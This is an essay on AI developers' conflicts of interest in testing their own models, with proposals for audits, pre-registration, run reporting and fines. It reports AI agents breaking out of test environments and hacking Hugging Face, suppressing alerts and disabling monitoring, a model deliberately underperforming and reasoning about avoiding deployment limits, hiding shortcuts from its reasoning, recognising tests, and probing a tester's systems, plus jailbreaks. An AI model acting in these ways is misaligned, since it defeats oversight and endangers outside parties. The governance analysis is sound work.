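Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. A Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), adds that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and propose requirements for evaluators, including measures against choosing the most lenient evaluator. The June plan had already proposed such measures, so it is odd that critics had to ask for them in October.

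Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its five proposals for legislation: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside companies with employee-level access, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before proceeding. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests. Europe, California and New York largely leave that step to the developer. Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies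 to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

Some critics think this is still too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the risk assessments, but asks who would perform them and who would decide what an assessment must contain. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for the report that a determined company would find hard to game.

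David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made nearly the opposite complaint. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry makes regulation serve its own interests. He had argued in October that the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill could bring much of Silicon Valley under the rules and hurt start-ups.

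The worry is fair, because large companies can benefit from strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies that are already huge, although amuse argues that a shortage of licensed evaluators could still delay a growing company. Large companies can also benefit from lenient rules that look strict. The October draft gives more support to this second concern, because its power to block models is narrow and it overrides state laws.

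Neither version of the charge fits the November plan as well, because the plan would constrain Anthropic too. But a delay that binds every company hurts Anthropic less than one it adopts alone. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day waiting period for now.

An AI company that argues for a bill has an interest but no conflict of interest, like a property developer arguing for planning permission for its own flats. The congressional offices that received the October draft knew who had written it, but outside experts couldn't point out its weaknesses until Politico published it.

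## Do the bias concerns apply to AI developers

When an AI company tests its own model and publishes the result, readers need it to be impartial, so it does have a conflict of interest, much like a property developer that summarises its neighbours' objections. The argument for treating the two alike runs as follows:

1. An AI developer gains from a favourable test result.
2. It controls steps that shape the record.
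3. The regulator relies on that record.
4. So the concerns about proponents apply to AI developers.

Most of the bias concerns also apply to AI developers, although AI companies have some reasons to be careful that property developers lack. The claim about the regulator needs changing.

### What the company stands to gain

A model that does badly in its safety tests may need months of extra work before it can go on sale, while rivals release theirs. The people who run the tests are paid by the developer and often own shares in it, so they are in much the same position as the auditors who went easier on an imaginary client.

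An AI company does have a stronger reason than most proponents to want accurate results, because it usually keeps running its model after release. The developer of the factory site, by contrast, may have sold every flat before the first flood. After an accident, an AI company could lose customers and face lawsuits, and legislators could tighten the law.

However, a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an early release is worth $2 billion to the company but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. If the accident would wipe out a company worth $100 billion, the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so the release looks profitable. For society as a whole, the expected damage outweighs the benefit unless the model's users gain at least another $3 billion. An accident that did $50 billion of damage wouldn't create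 this gap if the courts made the company pay for all of it. The company's own exposure therefore protects the public less against catastrophes, which the new AI laws are mainly about, than against moderate accidents.

Companies don't always try to look safe, either. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model needs extra safeguards. In the model's safety report, OpenAI explained that it couldn't rule out that level of risk. A proponent determined to hide every problem would have waited for proof. But a high rating for hacking ability also makes the product look capable, and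 it didn't stop the release, so the company had less reason to avoid it.

### Comparing the steps

Each step in planning has a rough equivalent in AI testing.

| Step in planning | Nearest equivalent in AI | How the company can tilt it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Telling regulators and the public about a model and its tests | Publishing late, or leaving out models that it uses only internally |
| Submissions | Findings from outside testers and warnings from staff | Limiting testers' access, or summarising their findings selectively |
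| Panel referral | Crossing a threshold that brings in outside review | Deciding that the model hasn't crossed it |

In 2025, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and a governance expert called the report "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Outsiders could therefore comment on the report only when people were already using the model. California's SB 53 now requires a report by the time of release, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*.

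The danger can start before a model is released, though. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, when agents running on them broke out of the test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

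Unlike a flood study, testing an AI model can itself cause harm. Testers learn most about a model's abilities from a version without safeguards, but that version can also do the most damage if it gets out.

The bias concerns about submissions apply more closely to AI developers. Irregular, a security lab, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, both tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, and OpenAI summarised their results. The summary included Apollo's awkward findings that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and that in some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI could have reported only that Apollo found low overall rates of deceptive behaviour, which was also true. It deserves credit for the fuller version, but unless the labs published their own reports, readers had to trust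 OpenAI to choose well what to include.

Warnings from staff are harder for outsiders to see. In a lawsuit in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General alleged that OpenAI and Altman had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. The case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT users, including children, so even if the allegation is right, it is little evidence of how the company treats warnings about dangerous abilities. Employees who object face the same structural problem as Boeing's engineers did, because they depend on the company for their salaries, whereas neighbours who object to a block of flats usually don't work for the builder.

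Panel referral fits AI developers least well, because there is often no panel to refer a case to. An AI company that decides its model hasn't reached a threshold is like a property developer who decides that moving the driveway has settled a neighbour's objection. But even if the company decides that the model has reached the threshold, the next reviewer may also work there. When GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "high" level, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

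### How testers can flatter a model

A planning consultant mostly makes choices about wording, while someone testing an AI model also makes choices that change the test results. The simplest of these is weak elicitation, which means doing too little to draw out what the model can do, because the report can then truthfully record the model's failures.

OpenAI did nearly the opposite with GPT-5.3-Codex. It gave the model 16 trials at each of 15 simulated network attacks and counted an attack as successful if any trial worked. The model succeeded at 12 of the 15. But it solved none of the challenges in another set of multi-stage attacks, which Irregular ran. Without inventing any data, a company in OpenAI's position could have emphasized Irregular's result to reassure people or its own result to impress customers.

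The choice of version matters too. The two outside labs tested what OpenAI called a "near-final" version. Hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor that blocks dangerous requests, but with earlier models attached to it. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly. That is plausible, because the monitor was the same kind of system throughout, but OpenAI had an interest in reaching that judgement because it wanted to release the model.

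Repeating a test can mislead people more than either of these. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one run of a safety test, perhaps because its answers are partly random. A company that runs the test once has a 5% chance of clearing the model by mistake. If it completes *n* independent runs and reports only the best one, the chance that it has a pass to report is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This comes to 23% for 5 runs and 64% for 20. The formula has the same form as the one for repeated attempts at a task, but the effect on safety is the reverse, because extra attempts within a run make a dangerous ability more likely to appear, while extra runs make the company more likely to find one in which it didn't.

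The table also shows how informative a reported pass is to a regulator who doesn't know about the other runs, assuming that 10% of models are unsafe and that a safe model passes any one run 95% of the time.

| Independent runs, best one reported | Chance that an unsafe model gets a pass | Chance that a model with a reported pass is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 6.7% |

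If the developer runs the evaluation once, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to 0.6%. If the developer runs it 20 times and publishes one pass, the chance falls only to 6.7%, so the regulator has learned very little, although the published result looks identical. A regulator who saw all 20 results for an unsafe model would typically find one pass and 19 failures.

Real runs are rarely independent. A model given the same questions again will tend to fail the same ones, so repeating the test is less useful to a company that wants a pass. But the company can adjust the model or its instructions between runs, which makes the results vary more.

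This bias can arise without anyone planning it. A run goes badly, someone looks for a software fault and finds one, and the team fixes it and starts again. If people look for faults only after bad results, they will tend to stop at the first good result, and they can justify every step they took.

One of OpenAI's simulated attacks shows why such a repair can be reasonable. The model had to steal a hidden file without setting off too many alarms. It found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alarms, and took the file. OpenAI removed the key and tested the model again. The model failed, and the published table records that result. Removing the key makes sense because it was a fault in the test. But OpenAI also called the method realistic, since a careless company might leave a key in a log. Readers can weigh this only because OpenAI described both results.

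Setting the threshold late has a similar effect. A company whose model has just completed 18 of 40 practice break-ins can set the danger level at 20. A company that chose its threshold early but worded it loosely can also decide what the words mean after it knows the score.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

There is good evidence of selective publication from a neighbouring field. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models using votes from people who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few large companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers found no private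 versions from academic labs.

They also tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies was due to chance and well within the margin of error, which was roughly 20 points either way. Chance differences of that size are large enough to help a company with many entries. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that margin implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical models would average about 22 points above their true level. Meta's versions presumably differed, so part of any advantage would have reflected real quality. Singh and colleagues couldn't measure what Meta gained because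 they couldn't see the private scores.

They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its success rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. A company could likewise train a model on familiar safety questions and raise its score without making it much safer.

The lead researchers work for Cohere, and they openly state that the company competes on the leaderboard and believed it was being treated unfairly. That makes the live test the more persuasive part of the paper, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of the organisers. The leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, not how dangerous the model is, so the paper is no evidence that any company has hidden a failed safety test. But it does show that large AI companies tested privately when they had the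 chance.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that rule. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging work when a model reached "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan reported that, according to the group, OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

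OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

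The critics didn't accept this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework wasn't ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already outscored every other model on tests of autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out complicated sabotage. The timing is harder to defend, because the company announced what its threshold meant in the same document that cleared the model. It also admitted there that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no robust way to set a threshold for it, and had relied on substitutes. So OpenAI's own experts decided whether the safeguards were needed, and the answer depended on an ability the company couldn't yet measure properly.

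This is the clearest parallel to a proponent ruling that an objection is irrelevant. OpenAI may well have believed its interpretation, just as the planning consultant may believe that trucks are irrelevant to a rezoning. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute is better evidence of how freely a company can interpret its own rules than of a breach.

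### What reviewers found in companies' safety reports

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has published grades for the leading AI companies twice in the past year or so. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December 2025 grades, which covered eight companies. Five of them had answered the institute's survey for the first time.

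Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C. The Future of Life Institute's summary shows that the highest grade for assessing risks was also a C+, which three companies shared, while the highest for sharing information was a B+. The reviewers therefore rated the leading company higher for sharing information about its work than for assessing the dangers of its models.

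The reviewers found that safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear account of who makes the final decision. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the companies made their promises depend on what competitors do. That may be reasonable, because a pause by one careful developer could leave development to careless ones. But it also lets a company revise the threshold as its models get closer to it, which is the late-threshold problem occurring over years.

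These grades are opinions. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averages their marks and keeps the individual ones confidential. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode, the group that disputed OpenAI's defence in February. But the panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers.

Google's recent conduct is the best evidence on the companies' side. Its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late and thin, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is 217 pages long and has sections on elicitation, independent testing, and whether the model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose.

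The accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), disclosed a mistake in a training run. Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts on its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

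Outsiders could hardly have discovered this. If Google had looked only at the written reasoning, it could have published the 61% fall in good faith as a safety improvement, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it. The disclosure embarrassed the company somewhat, though less than a hidden accident would have, and it supported Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

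Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length of Google's report but complained that Google switched between two older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He also found some of the scores impossible to interpret. A company can evidently volunteer a damaging fact and flatter itself in the same publication, so one candid disclosure is weak evidence that the rest is candid.

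### Who relies on the record

AI companies normally make their own release decisions, so there is often no regulatory decision for the record to support. In those cases, the claim that the regulator relies on the record is false if taken literally.

This makes the conflict of interest worse. The AI company's executives rely on their own staff's account of the risks and stand to profit, whereas a minister who reads a project developer's engagement report at least has no share in the profits.

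Public authorities depend on the company's records after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that comes from OpenAI's own admission. The complaint also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, even a state with the power to demand documents has struggled to look beyond the company's own account.

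OpenAI disputes this account, saying that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and worked constructively with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026; CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It has a point about the rest of the industry, since The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

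The lawsuit also gives companies a reason to disclose less. Its evidence includes OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Another company's lawyers might read that and advise against publishing its next training error. A property developer has the same incentive, but neighbours can at least see some of the activity for themselves, such as trucks arriving at the site.

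So the argument works with a broader third premise: whoever decides whether to release a model, or later reviews that decision, relies heavily on a record that the developer compiled. It then supports the same concerns about selection, framing and sincere misjudgement, but not the stronger claim that developers' tests are generally false. OpenAI and Google both published results that a cynical company would have left out.

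### Expertise and missing neighbours

The strongest reason to let AI companies run their own tests is that few outsiders know as much about the models. A council that distrusts a flood study can hire another hydrologist, but a regulator that distrusts a test of a new model has far fewer experts to choose from and needs the company's permission or a legal power to access the model.

Outsiders can also find serious weaknesses, however. OpenAI's hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the safeguards, and found six complete ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours. That jailbreak obtained a prohibited answer to roughly 78% of a set of test requests when the institute allowed itself up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI also noticed that skilled groups of testers succeeded faster,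 while less skilled ones spent longer and found nothing. Expertise clearly matters, but some people outside AI companies have it too. A company's superior knowledge is a reason for it to run the test, but that hardly justifies letting it choose which results other people see.

The check provided by the people at risk is harder to replace. The mother who wrote about the trucks could compare the consultant's summary with her own letter. An AI model that helps somebody attack a hospital may harm patients in another country who have never heard of the company, and nobody could have put them on a notice list. Hugging Face could be identified as an affected party only after the attack. Groups such as the Midas Project and writers such as Mowshowitz partly fill the role that neighbours play in planning, but they see only what the company publishes and have no personal knowledge of what is missing.

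This leaves AI companies with fewer natural critics than property developers have. It also removes one of the better arguments for letting a proponent run a step, which is that direct contact with the people affected can improve a project early. An AI company can talk to security experts and hospitals, but not to most of the people its model might harm.

### Models that recognise tests

Some tests can mislead whoever runs them, because a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will appear safer than it is. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars perform differently under test, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone at the company intending it.

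Suppose a model would break a rule in 10% of the cases it classified as real and in none it classified as tests. If it classified 90% of the testers' cases as tests, they would see it break the rule in 1% of cases. A government tester with no stake in the result would get the same figure as the company.

The example assumes the worst, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Mowshowitz noted that Gemini 4 Argon was much more aware of tests than its predecessor, but saw mixed evidence on whether this affected its behaviour. A model that suspects a test nearly all the time may also behave well in real use, if it suspects one there too. Testers still can't take a low rate of misbehaviour at face value.

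Government tests have other problems. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

Moving a test from the company to a public body would therefore remove the company's reasons to choose a flattering result, but it wouldn't make the model behave naturally. More would then depend on what people notice after testing. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, treats monitoring models in use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, alongside audits before release. AI companies also do much of this monitoring and investigating, and the warning that reached OpenAI in July came from Hugging Face.

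## Which safeguards would work for AI evaluations

Several outside bodies already test AI models or check what companies write about them. Most need the company's agreement, so the company has some influence over who checks, what they see and what they publish. The safeguards used in planning, aviation and pollution auditing could reduce that influence, but some rely on things that AI testing lacks, such as neighbours who know the site.

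### Outside checking in 2025 and 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies, often before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in public money. Its researchers remove many of a model's usual restrictions, set it difficult tasks and pass their findings to the developer. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute can't approve or ban a model. Companies take part voluntarily.

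This access is not guaranteed. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting the institute test it first. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

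The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Government testers rarely publish much, although Brundage and colleagues single out the British institute for sharing more than most.

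An American executive order of June 2026 added a classified process. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

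METR mostly checks a company's written argument instead of running a full set of tests. It began with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. Its most revealing review, from May 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests.

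The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five participants initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16. METR called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because the public had been using the model for months without credible reports that it was automating dangerous research.

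Anthropic had given METR internal documents and answered its questions in a shared chat channel. It could redact sensitive material from the review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication. It used neither power, and METR hopes to do without the veto in future. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an unfavourable review appear. It had also allowed METR to announce that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

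In a fourth kind of checking, outsiders test models without needing the developer's invitation. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish the results of its own tests, so developers could not drop an embarrassing result. But the tracker covers models that are already released, which is too late to stop a release. Gray Swan may also have customers among the companies it ranks, since it belongs to a group of firms that specialise in testing AI safeguards.

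| Checker | Who chose it | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Company and institute, by voluntary agreement | British taxpayers | Often before release, with fewer restrictions | Contract terms are mostly private; the institute publishes some findings |
| CAISI | Company and agency, by voluntary agreement | American taxpayers | Before release, often without safeguards | Contract terms are mostly private; few results appear |
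| METR, reviewing Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Mainly METR's donors | Internal documents and answers to questions | In May 2026 Anthropic could redact or veto |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | Unclear | Released models | Gray Swan |

Brundage and colleagues want to turn this patchwork into an auditing profession, whose members would verify companies' claims using non-public information and grade each audit by how much confidence it deserves. The cost estimates are rough.

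| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangers that standard tests bring out | Anything the company conceals |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
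| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Even small hidden runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all of the most advanced AI and level 2, soon, for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review among the first level 1 audits, and in January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Many of the co-authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that would carry out or promote such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. The title page lists their affiliations.

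### Safeguards that transfer directly

A company can register its test plan as easily as a property developer can submit an engagement plan. Before testing, it would file the scenarios, the model version, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the danger threshold with the regulator. This would prevent it from setting the threshold at 20 after seeing a score of 18 out of 40. Scientists already register their plans in advance, and Brundage and colleagues recommend doing so for audits. The regulator needs little more than a secure place to store and date the plans.

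Registering a plan for Anthropic's survey might have exposed two flaws. Anyone who read the questions beforehand could have noticed that the lowest answer covered every probability from 0 to 50%. The plan would also have had to say who would get a follow-up. Anthropic contacted only the five people who had not chosen the lowest answer, so it could correct anyone who had overrated the model but none of the eleven who might have underrated it. METR had no reason to think the company pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of those conversations.

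Testing a new model brings surprises, so the plan shouldn't forbid extra tests. The company could label them as unplanned and explain any departure from the registered plan. Registration won't help if the planned tests are too easy and nobody competent reads the plan.

Requiring a company to report every run stops it from running a test 20 times and publishing only the best result. This should be simpler in AI than in planning, because computers can log each test automatically, whereas nobody records every informal conversation between neighbours. The rule must define a run, since developers test constantly during training and many attempts crash. It could cover every run of a registered test and require the company to give a reason for each run it discards.

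Suppose a company omits 19 failed runs from its report but leaves them in its logs. An auditor who reads a random tenth of the logs has an 86% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁹) of finding at least one. If the company omitted only one run, the chance is 10%. If staff ran the test on a computer that keeps no logs, the auditor will find nothing. Tracking a company's use of computing power may expose a secret training run, but a safety test uses far less. Only a level 4 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale would reliably detect something that small.

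Until such audits exist, the people most likely to reveal a hidden run are those who worked on it, so protected reporting channels for staff matter even more here than in planning. If ten employees know about the run and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 26%. The true chance may be lower, because colleagues who hold shares and fear for their jobs may all stay silent. Brundage and colleagues cite surveys in which 39% of Boeing's authorised representatives perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

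The channel should therefore lead outside the company and protect people's pay and assignments as well as their jobs. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. It also lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. But a missing test result is not in itself such an incident, so a law that required companies to report every run should also protect anyone who reveals an omission.

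### Safeguards that need changes

Sending the regulator raw AI test results serves the same purpose as sending it the neighbours' letters. It would have exposed the miscounted survey answer immediately. Europe's Code of Practice already requires at least five random samples from each relevant test, but five can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its test runs, five samples have a 10% chance of including an example, while 100 samples have an 87% chance.

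AI evaluation results can't all be published on a website the way a council publishes letters, because some transcripts contain instructions for a cyberattack, and publishing the questions would let companies train their models on the answers. The regulator would need to receive the full results through a secure channel, while everyone else would get a redacted version. An external evaluator could compare the two versions and say whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR has done for Anthropic. The regulator also needs staff who can read the transcripts, or software that picks out the ones worth reading.

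Automatic triggers for outside review fail if the company decides whether the conditions have been met. A rule that sends every "dangerous" model to an external evaluator gives the company a reason to find its model safe. Letting people inside the company choose when to request a review is no better. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't.

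The trigger should be a fact that the company can't easily reinterpret, such as the launch of its most capable model, a serious incident or the passing of a year. Computing power is easy to measure, but Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on the amount used in initial training, because later training can also add much ability. The rule would have to cover models used only internally, which outsiders may not know exist. California's legislature passed a bill requiring outside audits, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Lawfare).

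Re-testing by a public body removes the company's conflict of interest, and Britain and the United States have some experience with it. It first needs a legal right of access, because September's dispute showed how easily a voluntary arrangement can lapse. The AI Act gives the European Commission such a power. Narayan has said that Britain could legislate if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

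The public body also needs money for computing. Britain's institute has warned that cheap tests can understate how well a model performs cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An underfunded body could repeat a company's weak test, get the same low score and appear to confirm the company's result. It would do better to re-test a few randomly chosen models thoroughly than to re-test all of them cheaply. It must also check that the version it tested is the one the company releases.

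Assigning auditors to plants and paying them from a common pool worked well in Gujarat, where plants had previously chosen their own. A similar pool looks affordable for AI companies. If ten companies each needed four audits a year at $1 million per audit, a levy would have to raise $40 million, or 0.1% of a combined turnover of $40 billion. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies, payment by insurers and pools run by regulators as options, but don't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence on how well they work.

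Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations because there are so few evaluators and they often specialise. Apollo Research mainly studies deception, for example, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A regulator could assign evaluators at random within each speciality, but it might have none left after excluding those with a conflict of interest.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus would also need a different formula. A chimney emits a definite amount of soot at a given moment, so it made sense to pay auditors for matching a re-test. A test of a model's abilities shows only the minimum it can do. If one evaluator gets a model to complete 12 of 40 practice break-ins and another gets it to complete 25, the second has probably just found better methods. Under a bonus for agreement, the second evaluator would lose out if the re-test was as weak as the first evaluator's work. The regulator should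 penalise only evaluators whose results fall well short of another evaluator's.

Evaluators working inside an AI company, as Amodei proposed in November, could see internal models, discarded runs and release decisions as they happen. Boeing's unit had that kind of access, but Boeing chose and paid its members, which an AI company should not do. The evaluators should also be free to talk to the regulator without clearing what they say with the company, and the job should rotate, because it is difficult to report people one has worked with for years. Even then, they would depend on company staff to tell them which meetings matter.

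### Public comment

The form of public comment used in planning wouldn't work for individual models, because nobody can identify the people at risk in advance. Most people also couldn't judge a test of a model's hacking ability, and giving them enough detail to do so might help an attacker.

People can still comment usefully on the rules before anyone tests a model against them. A company or regulator could publish a draft threshold and ask readers what they think its terms mean. The Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the wording of a public framework, and critics could have pointed out the ambiguity months earlier if somebody had asked them.

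Europe has also given experts a formal role. According to the news site TNW (2026), the AI Act's scientific panel began in June with 60 members. These experts can't replace local knowledge, but unlike a blogger, they can issue an alert that activates the Commission's investigative powers when a model presents a concrete risk across the Union.

### What current fines can deter

The deterrence condition *pF* > *G* gives very different results in Europe and California. The AI Act sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

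Suppose the company gains €200 million by hiding a bad result and releasing a model two months early. To deter this, the chance of detection and a full fine has to exceed 17%. The 26% chance that one of ten employees speaks up would be enough if the Commission believed the report and imposed the maximum fine. If the early release is worth €2 billion, the fine alone can't deter the company. If the Commission also recalls the model and that removes the whole gain, the chance of detection and full punishment has to exceed about 63%. But a late recall leaves the company with much of what it earned.

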